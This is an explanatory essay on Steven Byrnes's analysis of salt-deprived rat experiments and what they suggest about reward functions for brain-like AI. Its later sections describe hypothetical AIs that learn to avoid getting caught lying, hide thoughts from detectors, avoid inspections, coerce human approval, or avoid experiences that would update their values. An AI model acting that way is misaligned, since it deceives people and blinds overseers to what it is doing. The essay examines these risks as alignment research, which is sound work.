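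Other evidence suggests that the lever's connection with salt matters little. Sodium-trained rats had about the same advantage over potassium-trained rats whether the lever had delivered its reward after a number of presses or after a period of time, although other experiments had found that training with timed rewards makes rats ignore a change in the outcome's value. Dickinson re-examined the role of the lever's connection with sodium in 1986, and Dayan and Berridge cite that paper among studies of Pavlovian revaluation, in which animals use what they have learned about an outcome's identity. That classification fits Byrnes's reading and theirs equally well.

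Rats can connect a place with salt. In *A latent cue preference based on sodium depletion in rats* (2005), rats drank a salt solution in one compartment and water in another on alternate days. When both compartments were empty, sodium-deprived rats preferred the salt compartment and normal rats preferred the water compartment. These preferences reversed when the deprived rats were returned to normal and the normal rats were deprived.

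The trouble is that the cage ought to have the same effect in experiments on hunger and thirst. Balleine's rats had eaten pellets in the training box while full, so the box should have made them expect food, and hunger alone should have made them press more. It didn't. Nor did thirst alone increase pressing in Lopez and Paredes-Olay's rats. (Dickinson and Dawson's experiment can't help here, because it compared levers that had earned different rewards, and a general boost would raise pressing for both.)

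Byrnes could reply that Balleine's hungry rats may have put their extra motivation into entering the food magazine, which they did more often. Dickinson and Nicholas had sealed the magazine doors, so pressing the lever was one of the few things their rats could do. Repeating Balleine's experiment with the magazine sealed would show whether hungry rats then press more without having eaten the pellets while hungry. If they don't, the cage explanation would need salt to be a special case.

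### Why go to the lever?

In the Dead Sea salt experiment, the rats went to the salt lever and chewed it but kept ignoring the control lever. If expecting salt simply energises whatever comes to mind, it isn't clear why they didn't chew the control lever too, since they were in the same box with the same appetite.

The most likely answer is that the box wasn't a very good predictor of salt. Salt water arrived only just after the salt cue, and animals tend to learn less about a background when something else predicts the outcome better. The rats would then have a strong expectation of salt only while the cue was present. Thinking about or looking at the lever would strengthen that expectation, so approaching it would receive more valence than turning away. Dickinson and Nicholas's rats, by contrast, would have expected salt whatever they were thinking about, because they were always in the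 cage.

This explains the difference without a new mechanism, but Byrnes doesn't state it explicitly, and he describes what rats do in Pavlovian experiments as "somewhat random". A fairly direct test would be to give some rats salt water at unpredictable times with no cue, make them short of sodium, and then present a lever that had never signalled anything. Byrnes's account predicts that these rats would investigate the lever more than rats that had received plain water in the same box.

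### Is the difference between Pavlovian and instrumental?

On the standard view, the brain computes Pavlovian and instrumental values in different systems, which is why only the thirsty rats needed new experience. Byrnes thinks this distinction matters more to the experimenter than to the rat. Planning to press a lever and hearing a sound are both thoughts, and either can in principle produce both visceral and valence predictions. Instrumental experiments depend mostly on valence predictions only because plans tend to concern outcomes farther away.

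The two views lead to different predictions when an action takes effect almost immediately. Suppose pressing a lever immediately squirts salt water into the rat's mouth. Byrnes should expect depleted rats to press it without incentive learning, but on the standard view they should still need to taste the salt first. The experimenter would have to rule out that the rats were just approaching the lever as a cue, for example by having them push the same lever left for salt and right for water. A preference for the salt direction would favour Byrnes's view.

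Byrnes also objects to how psychologists use the word "instrumental". In a 1960 experiment by Logan, rats received food at the end of a hallway only if they took long enough to get there, but they ran too fast at least half the time. Psychologists have taken this as evidence that running towards food may not be instrumental. Byrnes replies that the rats imagined food at the end, liked the idea and went to get it, which he says is surely instrumental if anything is. He may be right about what moves the rats, but there is still a reason for the distinction, because some behaviour persists even when it makes the animal lose its reward.

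Dayan and Berridge offer another reason to separate the systems. Blocking dopamine receptors reduces the pull of a Pavlovian cue, and drugs that stimulate dopamine increase it, yet rats can still do incentive learning when those receptors are blocked. Byrnes can accept that cues and actions mostly use different predictions. The incentive learning result is harder for him to explain, because he places valence predictions in the striatum, and many models assume that dopamine carries the error signal that trains values there. If so, blocking dopamine should have prevented incentive learning. Dayan and Berridge leave the question open, suggesting that a single store of knowledge might serve both cues and actions, with actions less certain because the animal also has to judge whether the action will work.

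### Two complaints about "model-based"

Byrnes first objects that the term "model-based" lumps together an innate rule in the hypothalamus or brainstem and a learned model of the world in the cortex. The two have different origins, and only the learned model predicts anything. This is a good point, because the Dead Sea salt result needs both a learned prediction that salt is coming and a source for its new value. Calling the whole process model-based makes it sound as if the rat worked out the new value. But Dayan and Berridge saw this problem themselves, and their suggestion that evolution built in the valuation of basic needs is close to Byrnes's view.

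He also complains that the literature treats habits as model-free when the cortex is always modelling something. Biting one's nails involves a representation of the action, just as going out to buy candy does. This complaint is weaker, because "model-free" describes where an action's value comes from and doesn't imply that the animal doesn't represent the action. Byrnes himself says that after enough repetition, the thought of walking to the shelf can have positive valence without any thought of the candy on it, which means the action has a stored value.

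Some intermediate cases don't fit either side's labels neatly. Dayan and Berridge suggest that long training may make the predicted outcome less specific, something like "tasty food". An animal might then keep working for a food that has since made it ill, because it is no longer thinking of that food specifically. This would look like a habit even though the animal was still predicting an outcome.

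### Rats without a neocortex

Wirsig and Grill found in 1982 that rats without a neocortex can still revalue salt. Wolf, Dicara and Braun had already found that such rats drink more salt solution when depleted of sodium (*Sodium appetite in rats after neocortical ablation*, 1970). Both results fit Byrnes's claim that the rule for valuing salt lies below the cortex.

Work on decerebrate rats, whose brainstem is disconnected from the forebrain, supports the same conclusion for hunger. In *Chronically decerebrate rats demonstrate satiation*, hungry rats swallowed a taste that they had rejected when full, but they did not learn to reject a taste that was repeatedly followed by illness. So the lower brainstem can adjust its response to a taste according to need, but at least some learning about tastes requires the forebrain. The rule for sodium seems to require more than the lower brainstem, which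 is compatible with Byrnes's model because it also includes the hypothalamus.

Yet Wirsig and Grill's result also creates a difficulty for Byrnes's model, in which visceral predictions come from thoughts, and thoughts come mainly from the cortex. A rat without a neocortex should therefore have trouble predicting salt in the first place. Perhaps simple associations can reach the amygdala or striatum through the thalamus or older parts of the cortex.

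Stouffer (2006), in *The Neurobiology of Latent Learning in the Rat using Salt Appetite*, found that rats needed the entorhinal cortex and the hippocampus to learn which compartment had contained salt. Neither is usually counted as neocortex, so this doesn't contradict Wirsig and Grill. But it shows that rats need more than an innate rule and a simple association to use a place as a cue for salt. Byrnes's explanation of Dickinson and Nicholas depends on the cage being such a cue.

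Incentive learning appears to depend more on the neocortex. *The effect of lesions of the insular cortex on instrumental conditioning* (2000) reports that rats with damage to the cortical taste area learned to press levers and pull chains normally. But after eating their fill of one food, they adjusted their actions less than normal rats did. This difference appeared only in an extinction test, when the rats had to rely on memory. The result fits Byrnes's division between innate and learned routes. It also suggests that the memory of an outcome's value may be in the cortex, though Byrnes could answer that the damage removed the thought of the taste, which the striatum uses to make its prediction.

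### What else could explain the difference

Byrnes leaves open the possibility that salt differs from sugar water. Some visceral predictions could be easier to learn than others or fade more slowly, and the prediction of salt might be unusually strong. He thinks the literature shows that lever pressing still requires incentive learning when the outcome is salt. Dickinson and Nicholas's experiment gives some support for this, since their rats didn't favour a lever that had produced salt. But a null result is weaker evidence than a positive one. It would help to let some rats drink salt water while salt-depleted, then see whether they press more if their lever had produced salt rather than water.

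Byrnes is also unsure whether the salt-deprived rats used the innate route. They may have been slightly short of sodium at times while growing up, and their feed probably tasted a little salty. They could then have learned that salty things are good when sodium is low and applied that to the much saltier solution, as Dickinson and Balleine think rats do with water and dilute sugar.

Spector agrees that laboratory chow contains salt, but thinks we can safely assume that rats like these had never tasted a pure salt solution or used salt to recover from a shortage. He describes a 1965 experiment by Handal in which sodium-depleted rats received a salt solution for the first time. They licked vigorously within seconds, even at a concentration that rats normally avoid, and did the same for sodium bicarbonate but not for potassium or calcium chloride. Rats seem unlikely to have learned such a specific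 preference from a little salt in their chow. A cleaner test would repeat the lever experiment with rats raised from birth on food that never tasted salty, but always given enough sodium some other way.

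## What does the puzzle suggest about designing rewards for a brain-like AI?

Byrnes, a physicist by training who now works on AI safety, wrote *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* with the control of future AI in mind. But the post offers almost no advice on designing a brain-like AGI, his term for a hypothetical artificial general intelligence that works on the same principles as the brain. He presents his design ideas in other posts. One can also draw lessons from the rats' behavior, but these are inferences rather than his advice.

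The link between rats and AI is the reward function, the part of a reinforcement learning program that scores how well things are going. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes describes the innate drives of the Steering Subsystem as "roughly equivalent to the reward function". The programmers of a brain-like AGI would fill the role of the genome by writing the fixed rules, and the AI would learn the rest, including a valence prediction, which AI researchers call a value function. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he calls the reward function "by far our most important intervention point".

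Programmers would also face a problem that applies to the genome. Genes can't contain a rule about metal levers, because no rat's ancestors encountered one. Similarly, programmers can't know in advance how an AI will represent a person or a lie. A 2026 preprint of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* calls this a "symbol grounding problem".

### Creating a want in advance

The salt-deprived rats wanted the salt cue even though it had never led to anything they liked. This suggests that a fixed rule can make an AI want something new without trial and error, provided the rule receives the right learned prediction.

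A warehouse robot might learn to avoid technicians because inspections interrupt its work. When a technician approaches, it predicts an inspection with a strength of 1, and the learned valence is −2. Its programmers have written a rule that adds 5 times the inspection prediction to the valence whenever a fault sensor is on. The first time the sensor comes on, the total becomes −2 + 5 = 3, and the robot goes to meet the technician.

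Rules like this would be most useful for situations too rare or dangerous to train on. But the robot needs a reliable way to learn what predicts an inspection. Rats have taste receptors that detect salt, and a robot could have a switch that registers when someone opens its panel. No sensor that simple detects honesty or human wellbeing, which are closer to what people would want an AGI to care about.

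### What the reward function doesn't receive

A fixed rule can't use knowledge that never reaches it, which is how Byrnes explains the thirsty rats' behavior. An AI could likewise know that a plan will injure someone without this counting against the plan.

Suppose a brain-like AI's reward function subtracts 100 times the predicted chance of an injury, and this prediction shrinks to a fifth of its strength with each step into the future. The penalty for a certain injury is 20 points if it is one step away but only 0.16 points if it is four steps away, even though the AI may be equally sure of both. Its valence prediction could learn to apply the penalty at earlier steps, but only after the AI had injured people and received the penalty, which the programmers wanted to avoid.

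### Values that lag behind the rules

If programmers changed an AI's reward function, its learned values could lag behind, much as the thirsty rats' values lagged behind their thirst. A delivery robot that had learned to cut across flower beds would keep doing it after the programmers added a penalty for it, at least until it had incurred the penalty a few times.

The comparison isn't exact, because the rats' innate rules stayed the same and only their bodies changed. A rat can also feel that it is thirsty, so with experience it can learn one value for each state and switch between them. The robot might have no sign that its reward function had changed. Programmers could give it an input that identifies the current reward function, but it would still need experience with each one.

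How the new experience will generalise is also hard to foresee, as the dilute sugar water showed. In a 2026 post, *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, Byrnes suggests a toy model in which desires are a linear function of thoughts. One can write this as

V(x) = w · x

where x lists the features of a thought and w holds a learned weight for each. After an experience with prediction error δ, a standard learning rule adds αδx to w, where α is the learning rate. The value of any other thought x′ then changes by αδ(x · x′), so it changes more the more features the two thoughts share.

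Suppose a thirsty rat represents drinks by how watery and how sweet they taste. Plain water is (1, 0), and the rat has learned from experience that it is worth 8, so w is (8, 0). Before the rat tastes either one, dilute sugar water at (0.9, 0.1) is then worth 7.2, but strong sugar water at (0.3, 0.9) is worth only 2.4. In this invented example, the value of an untasted drink depends on features that the experimenter didn't choose and can't easily see. Similarly, an AI that has learned to ask before deleting a file may or may not ask before overwriting one, depending on how similarly it represents the two actions.

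### The 2020 post and its critics

Byrnes first wrote about the salt experiment in *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats* (2020). He uses "inner alignment" there to mean the problem of making sure that an AI pursues the goal its programmers intended. He argued that genes had done something similar by giving rats the goal of seeking salt before the rats had ever needed it. He doubted that any standard machine learning algorithm could do what the rats did.

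Byrnes wanted to know how the older, innate parts of the brain could tell that the cortex was thinking about salt. The brain might reward the cortex for sending a signal whenever salt arrives, but the cortex might then learn to send it whenever the body was short of salt, whatever it was thinking about. He preferred the idea of a separate learner, probably in the amygdala, that uses real tastes of salt to discover which patterns in the cortex come before them. He suggested that an AGI could have a similar module that interprets its thoughts and rewards it for "thinking about the right things", though he didn't know whether this was a good idea.

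One reader replied that an ordinary planning algorithm could match the rats. It would learn that the lever leads to salt water, then look up what salt water is worth to a salt-deprived animal. Byrnes answered that a planner that only has data on past rewards cannot look this up. The reader said most planning algorithms they knew of could evaluate the reward function in any state.

AlphaZero, a program that plays board games, can check the true result of an imagined position, while the later MuZero has to learn to predict rewards from those it has received. Byrnes edited the post to accept that a planner with full access to its reward function could do what the rats did. He still doubted that brains have such access, because real reward depends on hormones, thousands of pain receptors and calculations involving millions of neurons. Running all of that for an imagined situation seemed unrealistic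 to him.

The results with thirsty rats support Byrnes here, since a rat that could look up the value of sugar water shouldn't need to drink it first. But an AI's reward function is code, and a planner could run it on imagined outcomes. That would remove much of the lag in learned values, but the planner would then search for whatever scored highest under the rules as written, including their mistakes.

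Another reader objected to the claim that evolution had installed a goal. Natural selection favoured reproductive success, yet rats have no concept of it and ended up with a complicated set of drives. Byrnes replied that he was comparing programmers to the genome, which wires up the fixed parts of the brain, not to natural selection. This defends the comparison, but it doesn't resolve the reader's other concern, that a goal which sounds simple to people may need complicated machinery.

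In 2022 Byrnes wrote that he had drawn the line between the learned and innate parts of the brain in the wrong place, relied too much on the amygdala, and misdescribed why the rats chewed a lever that did nothing. He also noted that a naive reader of his post would expect rats to get things right the first time in experiments where they actually have to learn. In 2024 he marked the post as deprecated, saying it had "kernels of truth but also lots of mistakes and confusions", and sent readers to the new one.

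### Rewarding thoughts

After the corrections, Byrnes kept the idea of a reward that depends on thoughts, and he now applies it mainly to compassion. *Social drives 1* (November 2025) explains the idea with the example of a spider. Genes can build a detector for a large spider in view, but they can't directly detect one that a person merely knows is nearby. If only the sight were unpleasant, closing one's eyes would end the unpleasantness, and the brain would learn that unseen spiders are fine. Byrnes thinks visceral predictions, a term for which he cites the 2024 post, prevent this. These predictions respond to the thought of a spider, so the reward function keeps treating the unseen spider as bad. He thinks the suffering of a distant friend feels bad for the same reason, and calls this "Sympathy Reward".

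In *Reward Function Design* (December 2025), Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on outward behaviour and the state of the world. Under such a function, a penalty for lying is in effect a penalty for getting caught lying, so he expects an AI to learn to avoid getting caught. A reward function that responds to the AI's thoughts could penalise a lie even if nobody discovers it.

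But people often get around Sympathy Reward by looking away from someone who is suffering, coming to see them as an enemy, or persuading themselves that the person is fine, and an AI might do the same.

Byrnes quotes a more direct objection to this kind of training from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. They argue that penalising an AI whenever a detector finds bad thoughts partly trains it to have bad thoughts that the detector misses, so developers lose their tool for finding out what the AI is doing. Byrnes agrees that such training is almost certainly a bad idea for today's large language models.

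Byrnes thinks a brain-like AI could avoid the most obvious version of the problem because it would store beliefs and desires separately, updating beliefs with prediction errors and desires with rewards. The detector would take the beliefs as input, so the reward wouldn't directly push them into a form the detector couldn't recognise.

A week later, Byrnes added a correction. Suppose the AI already has two deceptive plans, and only one sets off the detector. If it happens to try the other, it avoids the penalty and becomes more likely to use that plan again. Separate updating may stop rewards from directly creating hidden thoughts, but rewards can still favour ones that already exist. This looks like a serious weakness, because a capable planner would consider many plans.

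One commenter accepted that the brain might use such a scheme for spatial tasks, but doubted that it uses one for anything as complicated as caring about other people's mental states. People also disagree about whether anyone should do this research. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* defends the research, but reports a fear that leading companies would adopt the techniques and break their own safety checks.

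### Changing desires after training

The longer an AI learns from its reward function, the more closely its desires will match that function, including any flaws in it. For example, an AI rewarded for human approval may learn to force people to approve. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (August 2025), Byrnes considers whether programmers could stop updating an AI's desires while letting it keep learning about the world.

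Byrnes thinks stopping all such updates at a fixed time would be too crude. Programmers might instead find a concept like "human flourishing" inside the AI, manually turn it into a very strong desire, and keep that desire from fading. He proposed a version of this in 2023 but has since become more pessimistic about it.

Another option is to update only in certain situations, which he thinks is part of how compassion works. The brain's detector for other people learns when someone is physically present. When nobody is there, it still responds to thoughts of people but stops learning, so most people don't gradually learn that it's fine to harm absent friends.

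The AI might also prevent the updates itself. Byrnes avoids cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted, and an AI with long-term plans would usually have a similar reason to avoid experiences that would change its desires. This makes the lag in learned values more worrying, because a thirsty rat will drink the sugar water and learn from it, but an AI that understood its own training might avoid the experience that would update its values.

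Byrnes has no neat solution. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* describes a dilemma about the signals that teach an AI what is good. If the AI keeps learning from them, new technology will eventually create situations where the signals no longer match what the programmers meant. If it stops learning from them, its understanding of the world will keep changing until what it learned earlier no longer means the same thing. His favourite plan, of which he says "I hate it and expect it to fail", is an AGI that wants to find the truth about the risks of superintelligent AI and tell people about it.

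### Will advanced AI be brain-like?

All this matters less if advanced AI doesn't work like a brain. Large language models don't keep beliefs and desires in separate parts that learn in different ways, a difference Byrnes calls a "huge disanalogy" with brains. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he assumes, without trying to prove it, that someone has already built a brain-like AGI, and he says the post is "moot" if his assumptions are wrong.

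He works on that case because he thinks an AGI built as a reinforcement learning agent would be much harder to align than current language models, as he explains in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025). He also thinks his argument about lying and getting caught would apply to future language models if their abilities came overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning. Unlike his claim that visceral predictions fade steeply, that argument doesn't depend on his theory of the brain.

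Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience*, which mentions Byrnes, gives some outside support for this research. It argues that AI researchers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules but have barely explored which training signals to use, and that neuroscience could still help there.

A different objection is that an AI may not need a special rule for compassion. *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* proposes that empathy arises by itself when a brain learns to predict reward. Byrnes's spider argument suggests that this empathy would fade. Someone else's pain may resemble one's own closely enough to feel bad at first, but a brain that keeps learning will notice that the other person's pain doesn't actually hurt it. This argument is weaker for an AI that stops learning after training, because the AI could keep any empathy it had picked up by accident.
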